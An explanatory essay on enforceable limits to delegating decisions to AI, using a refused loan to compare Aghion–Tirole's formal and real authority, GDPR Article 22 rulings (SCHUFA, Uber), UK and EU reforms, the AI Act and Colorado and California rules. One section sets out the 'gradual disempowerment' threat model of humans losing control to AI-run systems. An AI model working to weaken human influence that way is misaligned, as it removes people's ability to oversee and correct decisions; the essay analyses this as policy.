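# Defining enforceable limits on how much decision-making firms and states delegate to AI

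## What counts as delegating a decision, and what a limit could restrict

A limit on delegation is a rule about which decisions, or how many, a firm or a state may leave to an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Such rules already exist, though legislators and regulators wrote most of them separately and for narrower purposes. European data protection law restricts decisions that a computer makes alone. Some American states require a doctor to approve an insurer's refusal to pay for treatment, and Britain's financial regulators hold named executives responsible for what their part of a bank does. All of these rules are hard to enforce because delegation happens across millions of small decisions that nobody outside the organisation sees, and an organisation that has handed a decision over can nearly always point to a person who signed it.

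### One refused loan

A self-employed plumber asks a bank for £8,000 to replace a van and is refused. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) builds on a long-standing scheme by the human-factors researchers Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, which separates four stages that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. Each stage can be automated to a different degree. Splitting the choice into a recommendation and a decision, and adding an appeal at the end, gives six stages at which AI could be used in the plumber's case.

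Suppose a plumber applies for a bank loan and an AI only gathers the facts. It pulls the credit file, reads two years of bank statements and writes a page for the loan officer, who refuses the loan. The officer made the decision, but relied on a page in which the AI may have mistaken a quiet winter for a lost contract. Now suppose the AI scores the application instead. The plumber scores 540 and the bank refuses everyone below 580, so the officer has nothing to decide. The scoring model and the credit committee that chose the cutoff, perhaps a year earlier, together determined the outcome.

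If the system recommends a refusal, and the officer can confirm it with one button but must fill in a long form to override it, the officer is legally the one who decides, but this is true in practice only if officers sometimes fill in the form. If the system refuses on its own, no individual has considered this plumber, and the closest thing to a human decision is the bank's choice to install the system. Delegating only the execution is much less troubling. When an officer reads the file and refuses, and the AI sends the letter, the bank has delegated hardly any of the refusal. An appeal can change who made the decision in any of these cases. Even a careful refusal by an officer becomes the system's decision if a system hears the complaint and the bank treats its answer as final, whereas a person who works through the file afresh makes the decision a human one again.

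A rule that protects only the last step can leave much of the decision unprotected. In *Does the human still make the decision?*, benjosaur, a pseudonymous developer of AI tools for government, gives the example of public consultations. Sorting thousands of replies into themes shapes which policies seem reasonable to the officials who make the "final" choice, even though the sorting looks like clerical work.

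Commercial lending adds another complication, because the legal lender and the owner of the model may be different companies. Upstart, an American firm whose models assess borrowers for more than 100 banks and credit unions, stated in May 2026 that more than 90% of its loans were fully automated, "with no human intervention by Upstart". That figure covers only loans made, so it doesn't show how many refusals were automated. The partner banks have been the lenders of record, but Upstart's own national bank is to replace them as the main originator, according to *Who loses when Upstart becomes its own lender?* (Pape, 2026). The legal power to lend would then move from the partner banks to Upstart's bank, though the model could stay the same.

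### Authority on paper and authority in fact

For the purposes of a limit, delegating a decision means letting an AI system's output settle a matter that a person or body has the authority to decide. An output settles the matter if it goes through in all but extraordinary circumstances, even when an official signs the decision, but not if the official weighs it and might well reject it. Legislators have drawn the line in different places. Under Colorado's "material influence" test, for instance, an output counts if it was more than a trivial factor and affected the outcome.

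Some definitions are narrower. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, Google DeepMind, 2026) treats delegation as allocating a task along with authority, responsibility and accountability for it. That definition suits an engineer deliberately designing a handover. It would not cover a loan officer who keeps authority, responsibility and accountability on paper but has stopped reading the files.

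*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In its model, a superior learns enough to judge a proposal with probability *E*, and a subordinate learns enough to make one with probability *e*. An informed superior chooses for herself. With probability (1 − *E*) × *e*, the superior is uninformed, the subordinate has a proposal, and the proposal goes through. To use invented numbers, suppose the bank's officer has time to examine one file in ten properly, and the system produces a recommendation for 95% of files. The officer holds formal authority over every loan, but the system holds real authority over 0.9 × 0.95, or about 86% of them.

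In Aghion and Tirole's model, an uninformed superior does better by accepting a proposal than by guessing, so long as the two parties' interests overlap at all. Rubber-stamping therefore doesn't require laziness, and overload, urgency and a wide span of control (many subordinates per superior) all make it more likely. The result is nominal review, meaning human approval without independent examination. Aghion and Tirole had in mind people with careers and perks to pursue, and a scoring model has neither. But rubber-stamping results from the superior's information gap, and that gap is large for an officer dealing with a fast, opaque system.

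### Why limit AI that does what its user wants

The case for restricting a model that works is less obvious than a bank's reasons for restricting a faulty one. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, January 2025) sets out the fullest version of that case in six steps.

Kulveit and colleagues observe that economies, states and cultures on the whole produce outcomes people want, but that nothing guarantees this. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and also because the systems need them to work, pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies. If AI does that work instead, both kinds of influence weaken, since a strike has no force against an employer who can run without the strikers. Where a system already rewards something harmful, AI will pursue the reward more effectively than people did. The damage then spreads, because those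 with economic power gain political influence and use it to change the economic rules. If enough systems drift in this way together, people end up unable to command resources or affect outcomes, even if every AI system follows its instructions. Kulveit and colleagues expect that condition to be permanent.

Competition pushes firms to delegate decisions to AI even if nobody wants that outcome. A firm that keeps strict human oversight loses ground to one that cedes control to faster systems. Firms and workers also stop investing in skills they expect machines to take over, which makes delegation harder to refuse later. States face the same pressure from rival states, and rulers have a further incentive because an AI administration does not build its own power base or resist orders. Customer demand may add to the pressure. The *Mills Review* of July 2026, commissioned by Britain's Financial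 Conduct Authority (FCA), described retail finance moving towards services that are "AI-enabled, continuous and delegated". Research for the FCA found that a fifth of British adults, about 11 million people, were likely to use AI that acts on its own within goals they set.

People could begin to lose influence over decisions before those decisions are fully automated. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous agents. If such teams are more efficient but their work drifts away from the values of people working without AI, a limit that only requires a human to be present will not prevent the early stages of this process, because humans will still be present throughout them. In the final stage, a whole civilisation could be in the loan officer's position, where, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*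 (2026) puts it, "formal authority could persist while effective influence disappeared".

This argument is a chain of conditional claims, and much of its support is historical analogy. The most telling example is the rentier state, which lives on oil or similar revenue and can more easily ignore its citizens because it depends less on their taxes.

The opposing case starts from individual decisions, which people often make badly. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, cites research suggesting that algorithms could set bail better than biased or inattentive judges and diagnose better than many doctors. Those studies date from 2017 and 2018, so they probably understate what current systems can do. Caputo adds that a fault in an algorithm is often easier to find and correct than a fault in a person. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority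 to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of a hiring manager who wants to discriminate by race or sex. Similarly, if the loan officer is prejudiced against the self-employed, a rule requiring the officer to make the decision prevents the plumber from getting the van.

Other critics doubt that this drift would happen. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of gradual disempowerment include only feedback that makes things worse and leave out the resistance and open conflict that earlier technologies met. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) sets out a framework in which humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems.

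Kulveit and colleagues already assume that AI will decide better, and give that as the reason people lose their leverage, so the point about better decisions does not really answer them. It does show that where the AI is the better judge, decisions kept for a person are worse on average, and somebody like the plumber is harmed as a result. Jedlička's objection is stronger, because their argument depends on the pressure to delegate going largely unopposed. But a legal limit on delegation is one form of opposition, so the objection is hardly a reason not to write one. Kulveit and colleagues themselves expect limits to serve mostly as stopgaps. The more value a limit sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get round it, and a country that adopts limits on its own may fall behind.

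### Why computing power is easier to cap

A limit on delegation is naturally compared with a cap on computing power. A government could restrict the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model, or the number of advanced chips on one site. Few companies can make these chips, large clusters of them use conspicuous amounts of electricity, and an inspector can count them. Better training methods would weaken the cap by getting more out of the same hardware, but the parties would at least agree on what to measure.

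Delegation offers nothing comparable to count. Refusing the plumber a loan takes very little computation, possibly on a model the bank bought years ago, and the refusal leaves the same record whether the officer studied the file or clicked through it. A regulator wants to measure how an output relates to somebody's judgement, inside thousands of organisations at once. A compute cap could not replace that measurement, because it would slow the arrival of more capable systems but still let a bank leave every loan decision to a simple scorecard.

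### An older parallel, and six forms of limit

Legislatures have long delegated decisions to more expert bodies, and Caputo draws on the American rules for doing so. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and must be very explicit when it delegates power over questions of major significance. The agency must give its true reasons, not ones invented afterwards, and must consult the public before it makes a rule. Courts that cannot judge the substance of a technical decision can still check whether the agency considered the evidence and explained itself. Caputo suggests that some choices about AI, such as critical risk thresholds or the military use of autonomous systems, might likewise have to stay with humans or under close human direction.

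The parallel is weaker when it comes to enforcement. Congress delegates by passing a statute, which a court can read, but the officer who stops reading files creates no such document and still holds the same formal authority.

Limits on delegation to AI take six main forms:

- A sign-off rule gives a decision effect only after a person approves it.
- A reserved decision is a kind of decision that only a human may make, whatever the quality of the AI.
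- A cap, or overseer ratio, restricts how many machines, agents or automated decisions there may be for each human supervisor.
- A staffing minimum requires a set number of people present or on duty, whatever the machine can do.
- A proficiency requirement obliges an organisation to keep people able to do the task without the machine.
- A named accountable person is an identified individual who answers personally for an activity, including its automated parts.

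A bank could be under several of these limits at once. It might need an officer's signature on each loan refusal, one supervisor for a set number of automated decisions, and a director who answers for all its lending. The case for strict limits also depends on the decision. Tomašev and colleagues argue for tighter control over tasks whose effects can't be undone, and for more costly oversight where results are hard to check.

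### Four questions to ask of any limit

A limit on delegation has to specify what it counts, because delegation in finance can look rare or routine depending on the unit. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey run jointly with the FCA, found that 75% of firms were using AI. The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk* counted uses instead of firms, and reported from the same survey that 55% of uses involved some automated decision-making and only 2% were fully autonomous. A Cloud Security Alliance survey of June 2026, reported by CIO Dive, found AI agents at 62% of financial firms. Of those firms, 93% gave the agents autonomy, which is about 58% of all the financial firms. A law allowing banks to delegate "a tenth of decisions" would have no clear meaning until someone defined what counts as one decision,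 and a bank that could choose the definition would choose one that suited it.

One test of a limit is whether an outsider can observe compliance. An inspector can see whether two people are in a room, or whether a signature came before the refusal letter, but cannot as easily tell whether the signatory thought about the plumber. Lawyers call an easily checked limit a bright-line rule, and contrast it with a standard, such as "meaningful" control, which somebody has to apply by judgement afterwards. Regulators start with limited evidence about how firms use AI. In 2026 the UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* still took its adoption figure from the 2024 survey, which records what firms choose to report about themselves, while the regulators worked on a new survey.

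An organisation can easily comply with a sign-off rule without changing who decides. A bank officer who must approve 400 refusals in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, so the bank can comply fully while the AI system decides nearly all of them. Requiring a named accountable person can also leave the decisions with the system, since, as benjosaur remarks, somebody might gladly take the blame for decisions they never make. But the requirement can give that person a strong personal reason to find out how the decisions are made.

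Any limit that depends on human attention may weaken as the AI improves. Athey and colleagues adapted Aghion and Tirole's model to a human working alongside an AI. The human chooses how much effort to put into learning the facts, and each improvement in the AI makes that effort less worthwhile. In a simple version of the model, where the AI has the final say and finds the right answer with probability *E*, the human's chance of knowing the facts is 1 − *E*. If *E* rises from 0.5 to 0.9, that chance falls from 50% to 10%.

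Giving the human the final say helps somewhat. The chance then becomes 1 − *βE*, where *β* measures how well the AI's preferred choice also suits the human. If *β* is 0.8, the same improvement in the AI lowers the chance from 60% to 28%. Athey and colleagues find that an organisation can sometimes do better with a less reliable AI than it could have had, solely because its people then stay attentive. A sign-off rule written for the weaker AI would keep the same wording after the upgrade, but each signature would have less than half as much scrutiny behind it. A staffing minimum does not weaken in this way, although the people it keeps on duty may have less and less to do.

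## The European ban on solely automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, is probably the broadest existing limit on delegating decisions to AI. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if that decision has serious consequences for them. France adopted a version of this rule in 1978, and a 1995 EU directive required every member state to have one. The GDPR has applied since May 2018, and a firm that breaches Article 22 can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

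### What Article 22 covers

If the plumber had applied to a bank in Frankfurt, Article 22 would have covered the case only if the bank had made a decision, the decision rested solely on automated processing, and it affected the plumber seriously enough.

The GDPR does not define "decision". Refusing a loan clearly is one, but notes that an AI prepares for a loan officer probably aren't. "Automated processing" includes profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone automatically, for instance by predicting whether they will pay their debts. The ban applies only if the decision has a legal effect on the person, such as the loss of a state benefit, or a "similarly significant" effect. The GDPR's examples of significant effects are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and the automatic rejection of a job applicant.

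Even then, a firm can automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. A firm relying on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automation must contain its own safeguards. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity.

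These exceptions make Article 22 much weaker than a rule that reserves the decision for a human. If a loan applicant consents, the bank can automate the refusal, and a person reviews the file only if the applicant asks. Consent must be freely given, so a bank that lends only to people who tick the box may not have valid consent. It might instead argue that automation is necessary for the contract. This is difficult under guidance that Europe's data protection authorities issued in 2018, because automation is not "necessary" if a less intrusive method would work equally well. The authorities accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need a machine to draw up a shortlist, but a bank that already employs loan officers has a weaker case.

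### The gap that "solely" leaves

Suppose a bank's system recommends refusing an application and an officer confirms the refusal with one click. On a literal reading, Article 22 no longer applies, because a human took part. The applicant would then be worse off than at a fully automated bank, where they could insist that a person look at the file. The bank could therefore avoid its obligations by employing someone to confirm the system's recommendations without reviewing them.

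The 2018 guidance rejects that reading. Under it, a firm cannot avoid Article 22 by faking human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. But the guidance does not bind courts, and applying it requires finding out what the officer actually did.

Firms can also divide a decision between them. If one company calculates a credit score and another refuses the loan, the first can argue that it decided nothing, and the second can argue that it used its own judgement. The EU's highest court considered this arrangement in 2023.

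### SCHUFA and the score that was already a decision

SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, sells lenders a score that predicts how likely a person is to repay. A lender turned down a loan applicant, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA had supplied negative information. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held and asked it to delete entries OQ considered wrong. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its customers made the decisions. The data protection authority of the state of Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA, so OQ challenged the authority in the Wiesbaden administrative court, which referred the case to the EU Court of Justice.

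In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that the score itself could be an automated decision. It read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a probability, and the calculation was plainly profiling. To judge the effect on OQ, it relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases. When a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, the agency that produces the score has made the decision.

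The court also considered what would happen if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring, because it would have decided nothing, and the lender could not explain a method it did not know. OQ would then be unable to use their rights against either company. The court added that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so a firm can break it even if nobody has objected.

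The ruling largely closed the gap between firms. It also made compliance harder for credit agencies, because these decisions are allowed only under one of the three exceptions, and most borrowers have no contract with the agency that could satisfy the contract exception. Germany has a statute on credit scoring, but the Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that it validly authorised such decisions, and the Court of Justice left that question to the German judges.

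The court gave no figure for "draws strongly". An auditor could compare scores with decisions across thousands of loan applications, which is far easier than establishing what an officer was thinking. If the bank refused 99% of applicants below the cutoff, the score was presumably decisive, whereas a refusal rate of 70% would suggest that somebody was probably using judgement. The comparison is less informative when the score is accurate, because careful officers would then agree with it nearly every time, and their decisions would look the same as those of officers who never read the files.

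A second ruling, in February 2025, made the prohibition more useful to individuals. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. Where a company claims a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation.

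### The Uber drivers and the symbolic reviewer

Eight months before SCHUFA, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal addressed the other gap, where the firm can point to a human reviewer. Uber had closed the accounts of drivers in Britain and Portugal after its systems flagged signs of fraud. The drivers, backed by a British union, argued that software had dismissed them. Uber replied that specialists in its risk team had examined the cases and that it closed an account only when two employees agreed. In March 2021 the Amsterdam district court accepted Uber's explanation.

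The Court of Appeal reversed that finding in April 2023. Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge the reviewers had, or that they did much more than accept what the software indicated. The drivers received standard messages and had no real chance to answer the accusation before they lost their income. The court concluded that the human review was not much more than a symbolic act, so the decisions counted as solely automated. In related judgments on the same day, it applied similar reasoning to some of the systems that Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company, used to manage drivers.

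The Court of Appeal looked for evidence of real examination, such as a relevant qualification, a reason specific to the driver or a conversation with the person accused, and did not need to know what the reviewers had been thinking. It also expected Uber to produce this evidence, which matters because a driver cannot see what a risk team does. A firm that wants to rely on its reviewers therefore has to keep proof of what they did.

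The judgment is weaker as a general limit. Courts outside the Netherlands need not follow it, and a better-advised company could make its human review look meaningful by giving reviewers training certificates and a form for recording their reasons, which an AI could help them fill in. Enforcement was also slow. The drivers waited more than two years for the appeal ruling, and in October 2023 a Dutch court ordered Uber to pay about €584,000 in penalties for failing to disclose required information.

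### Britain defines human involvement and lifts the general ban

Britain kept the GDPR in its domestic law after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, and anyone assessing that involvement must consider how far the decision was reached by profiling. A click without any examination should not count as meaningful involvement. The British statute now includes roughly the test that the Amsterdam court had to infer from the word "solely".

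Parliament lifted the general ban in the same reform. A British bank can now refuse the plumber automatically without consent or proof that automation is necessary. It must tell the plumber about the decision and let him or her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Significant, solely automated decisions that use sensitive data remain prohibited, with narrow exceptions.

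This arrangement has some merit. If a bank can lawfully automate refusals, it has less reason to employ people just to click through them, and the staff it saves could examine complaints properly. But a person then reviews a refusal only after it has been made, and only if the applicant asks. If a bank refused 1,000 applicants and 30 of them complained, nobody would read the other 970 files. Applicants who do not know that the system made a mistake have little reason to complain.

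Article 22D also lets ministers specify, in regulations that Parliament must approve, cases in which human involvement does or does not count as meaningful. They could make a vague standard into one that an inspector can check, for example by specifying that approval without access to the file is not meaningful involvement. They could also declare a cursory procedure sufficient.

British public bodies have an older obligation, the duty of inquiry, which applies whether or not a decision is solely automated. In *Tameside* (1976), a case about a minister's intervention in a council's plans for its schools, the House of Lords held that a decision-maker must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to gather the information needed to answer it. A benefits official who stops a payment because a system has flagged a claimant, without finding out what the flag means, may have breached this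 duty even if the system was only advisory.

The duty also has limits. Courts largely let the public body decide how much inquiry is enough, and intervene only if no reasonable body would have stopped there. A claimant normally has to start a case within three months and may not know that the official used an AI system. The duty does not apply to an ordinary commercial lender, so it would not help the plumber.

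### The attempt to recast Article 22 as a permission

The European Commission proposed a change in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to digital laws. The new Article 22 would have replaced the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a provision that a decision "may be based solely on automated processing" in the same three situations as before. The Commission's explanatory recital, which appears in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), described such decisions as "allowed when specific conditions are met". AK Europa's *Digitaler Omnibus* (2026), a paper from the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that the Commission was abandoning a general ban.

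The change in wording matters less than it seems, because a rule allowing firms to automate decisions only in three situations permits the same decisions as a rule banning automation except in those three. It could still have some effect, since courts tend to read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly, and the Court of Justice described Article 22 as a prohibition in its SCHUFA ruling.

The Commission's addition to the contract exception would probably have changed more. It would have let automation count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have taken the same decision. Under the strict reading in the 2018 guidance, having a loan officer who could decide counts against a bank's claim that automation is necessary. Under the Commission's version it would not, so a bank could automate most of its lending without asking for consent.

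The member states, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, deleted the amendment in their first draft in February 2026, according to *Assessment of the first draft* by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups that welcomed the deletion. *Digitaler Omnibus DSGVO* (2026), a lobbying letter from April 2026 in the German parliament's register, complained that the second draft hardly differed from the existing law and so missed the aim of making fully automated decisions workable for the future.

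By May the Council's draft again included an amended Article 22, but with the old wording (Council of the EU, 2026). It restored the "right not to be subject" to solely automated decisions, along with the three exceptions and the right to human intervention. *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (Barczentewicz, 2026) explained that the Commission's point about contracts remained only in a recital. Recitals help courts interpret a law but are not binding. Barczentewicz, whose institute had supported much of the Commission's reform, considered the point about contracts the most useful clarification in the proposed article and regretted its move to a recital.

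The May draft also tasked the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, with specifying criteria for profiling decisions under Article 22. Barczentewicz objected that regulators would be defining the law they enforce. His concern is fair, especially since the board's guidelines are hard to challenge in court. But detailed criteria could improve the limit on delegation, because a bank can't tell from "solely" or "draws strongly" how much examination is enough.

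The Council of the EU's June note, *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), recorded no further changes to the article or its recital. The member states then agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, and the Council's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced it the same day. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), though the German objections it described concerned cookies. The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027. Negotiations between the institutions have to wait for that, as White noted in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Until the institutions agree, the original Article 22 and the court's interpretation of it remain in force.

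### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act addresses the same problem through system design. Article 14 applies to "high-risk" systems, a category that includes most systems for scoring an individual's creditworthiness and those that employers use to hire people, dismiss them or allocate work. Developers must build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

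These duties apply whether or not the final decision is solely automated, so a bank could not avoid them by adding an officer who just clicks to approve the system's output. An inspector can check whether an override button exists and whether the officer has been trained. But Article 14 mainly ensures that overseers are able to intervene. It doesn't limit how many cases each overseer handles, so the inspector would also need to check that officers have time to use the button.

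The article is much more exact about remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for instance by comparing faces on a camera feed with a database. An organisation may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Uses in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum are exempt where the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law. Many of the most likely users of the technology work in those fields, so the exemption could remove much of the rule's practical effect.

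Two reviewers are useful only if they work independently. Suppose each would catch 60% of false matches. If they examine the images separately and their errors are unrelated, 16% of false matches get past both, compared with 40% for a single reviewer. If the second follows the first, the figure stays at 40%. Even separate reviewers may make the same mistake, because they see the same two similar faces and the same high confidence score. Uber, too, said its procedure required two employees to agree, but this did not persuade the Amsterdam court that anyone had really examined the cases.

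None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but according to the law firm Heuking's summary, *AI Omnibus 2026* (2026), Parliament and the Council postponed them, and the Council gave final approval on 29 June 2026. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for credit scoring, employment and biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as machinery.

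## Colorado and California: when an AI output counts as the decision

From 1 January 2027, California and Colorado will each regulate the use of AI in decisions about jobs, loans, housing, education and health care. California's privacy rules apply only if the technology "substantially replaces" human decision-making, which is close to the European idea of a solely automated decision. Colorado's law applies if an AI's output "materially influences" a decision, even when a person made it. An employer that uses the same hiring tool in the same way in both states could therefore owe rejected applicants an explanation only in Colorado.

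### California's test of human involvement

California's rules fall under the California Consumer Privacy Act, the state's main privacy law. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that a system substantially replaces human decision-making if a business uses its output to make a significant decision without human involvement. A person's involvement counts only if they know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

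A loan officer who confirms the AI's refusals with one click fails this test, however senior or well trained, because the officer has looked at nothing except the AI's output. The rules therefore still cover a bank whose review is nominal. If its officers do read the files, the bank is exempt, and its applicants get neither the notice nor the appeal that the rules provide.

A business covered by the rules must tell people about the system before collecting their data for use in it. It must also let them opt out of the automated decision or appeal to a person who can overturn it. Employers need not offer either option if the tool only assesses how well applicants could do the job, works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate.

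The rules also leave out many smaller organisations. According to Zweifel-Keegan, they cover a business only if it has annual revenue of roughly $28 million, handles the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earns more than half its revenue from selling or sharing that information. A landlord with a few dozen flats could let software choose every tenant and not be covered.

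### Colorado's lower threshold

In May 2026, Colorado replaced a broader 2024 AI law that had never taken effect with *Senate Bill 26-189*. The new act applies only if the AI output is a "non-de minimis" (more than trivial) factor in the decision and affects the outcome, for example by scoring, ranking or recommending. It has no size threshold, and it also covers insurance and essential government services.

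CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, objected that this threshold was much lower than California's. It wanted the state to presume that general-purpose AI tools fall outside the law wherever a human keeps full authority over the decision. That would have exempted such a tool when used for lending, even if the loan officer with that authority never exercised it.

The act does have a long list of exclusions:

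- everyday software such as calculators, databases, spell-checkers and spam filters, and spreadsheets that need human analysis and do not use machine learning;
- tools that a person uses "solely to summarize, organize, translate, draft, route, or present information" for human review;
- chatbots that nobody markets or configures for these decisions, if their usage policy forbids such use;
- low-stakes or routine decisions, such as scheduling and customer service triage;
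- advertising, search and content moderation;
- cybersecurity, fraud prevention, and checks for money laundering or sanctions.

The act also exempts most health-care organisations, except when they act as employers, and treats insurers as compliant if they follow Colorado's existing law on insurance algorithms.

The exclusion for summaries is the hardest to apply. An AI that writes a page about the plumber for the loan officer is outside the act only if the page contains no score, recommendation, prediction or "other inference" that materially influences the decision. Draft rules from August 2026 defined an inference as any opinion, characterisation or non-objective conclusion. Under that definition, a table of monthly income is a summary, while a sentence calling the income unstable is probably an inference. But a page could express no opinion and still lead the officer to refuse the loan,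 for example by leaving out the plumber's three best months.

The fraud exclusion might also put a case like that of the Uber drivers outside the act. Such a case might fall outside it anyway, because the act's employment provisions cover only work that could create an employer-employee relationship.

### Coverage does not forbid use

An employer in Colorado may let software choose every new employee. If the software materially influences its decisions, the employer must give notice that it uses such software. Within 30 days of rejecting someone, the employer must describe the decision and the software's role in it in plain language. The applicant can ask to correct factual errors in the data and to have a person reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The employer must keep records for three years.

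Under the August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), these explanations could not just refer to a firm's "internal standards", but they could state that a credit score of 580 led to automatic denial. A firm that could not explain how the tool had influenced the decision would be in breach. This requirement comes closest to a restriction on use, since relying on a system whose outputs nobody at the firm could explain would be risky.

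### Presuming influence until the firm disproves it

Outsiders can rarely tell whether a score changed someone's mind, so the legislature allowed the attorney general to write rebuttable presumptions. Under such a presumption, the state assumes that the output influenced the decision unless the firm produces evidence that it did not.

In August the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) invited comments on two versions, which would apply under the same three conditions. First, the tool must produce a score, ranking, recommendation or similar output about the person. Second, the decision-maker must see that output, or the firm must use it to screen what the decision-maker sees. Third, the decision must be consistent with the output.

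The versions differed over what made a factor trivial. Under Standard 1, an output was trivial only if its effect was trifling or incidental, no matter how much weight other factors carried. A firm could rebut the presumption by showing, for example, that the manager had recorded a judgement before seeing the score. Under Standard 2, an output could count as trivial if other information played a "significantly larger role". The firm would need to show that someone with the authority and understanding to make the decision had independently reviewed substantial other information, and that it supported the outcome.

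Suppose interviews count for 90% of a hiring decision and the AI score for 10%. Two finalists do equally well at interview, and the one with the higher score gets the job. The score determined which finalist was hired, so Standard 1 would treat it as an influence. Under Standard 2, the employer could argue that the interviews played a much larger role. Byte Back (2026), a law firm's blog, predicted that firms would find it easier to escape the act under Standard 2.

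The department chose Standard 2 in its October draft. Crenshaw (2026) welcomed the choice on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*. That choice made compliance harder to check. An inspector can easily verify that a manager entered a judgement at 10:02 and opened the score at 10:05, but deciding which of two factors played the larger role takes judgement.

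The attorney general adopted the rules on 19 November 2026, though they were not yet final in early December. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter for recruiters, quotes the adopted text. An output that ranks, scores, classifies or recommends is "presumed to Materially Influence" the decision if the firm reviewed it before or during the decision-making process. To rebut this, the firm can offer evidence that the person deciding:

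- independently reviewed or analysed substantial information other than the output;
- had "the time reasonably necessary" to do so;
- had the authority to conduct such a review;
- had the relevant expertise.

Evidence that the firm decided against the output also counts. The plain wording refers to the decision in dispute, but records of the same manager overruling the tool in other cases would presumably help too.

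Neither August version mentioned time. Time is a valuable addition because firms and investigators can both calculate it from ordinary records. The bank officer who had 72 seconds for each refusal would struggle to show that this was long enough to read two years of bank statements.

### One hiring manager under both laws

A manager at a company large enough for California's rules to apply has one job to fill and 20 applicants. A tool scores each applicant.

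If the manager interviews all 20 and never sees the scores, neither law should apply, because the output played no part in the decision. But if 100 people had applied and the tool had cut the list to those 20, both laws would apply to the 80 rejections, even if the manager never saw the scores. California would treat the rejections as decisions without human involvement, because nobody considered those applicants. Colorado's act would cover them because it expressly includes outputs that constrain a decision.

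Now suppose the manager reads work samples, interviews everybody and also looks at the scores. According to Staney, the adopted Colorado rules include almost exactly this example. Colorado presumes the scores materially influenced the decision because the manager saw them while deciding, but the employer can probably rebut that presumption with evidence of the manager's review. California's rules don't cover the decision if the manager understood the scores, weighed them with the other information and was free to choose anyone. A conscientious manager who kept no notes would therefore be worse off in Colorado.

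If the manager hires the top name on the list without looking at anything else, both laws apply. The employer has no evidence to rebut Colorado's presumption, and the manager fails California's test by ignoring all other relevant information. The hire is still lawful, but in Colorado the employer must give the 19 rejected applicants explanations, and they can ask for a human review. In California the employer must have given advance notice and, unless the exception for assessing ability applies, offered an opt-out or an appeal.

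A more common practice is probably to interview only the five highest-scoring applicants. Even a careful choice among those five is not evidence that the manager independently reviewed the other 15. Both laws would probably cover the decision to reject those 15.

### Does agreement show influence?

The US Chamber of Commerce objected to presuming that an AI output influenced a decision whenever the outcome was consistent with it. Crenshaw argued that this confused correlation with causation. The presumption would apply even when a trained reviewer independently reached the same conclusion as the tool, so the rule would penalise accuracy and give firms less reason to pay for human review. The statute requires that the output affect the outcome, and agreement alone does not establish that.

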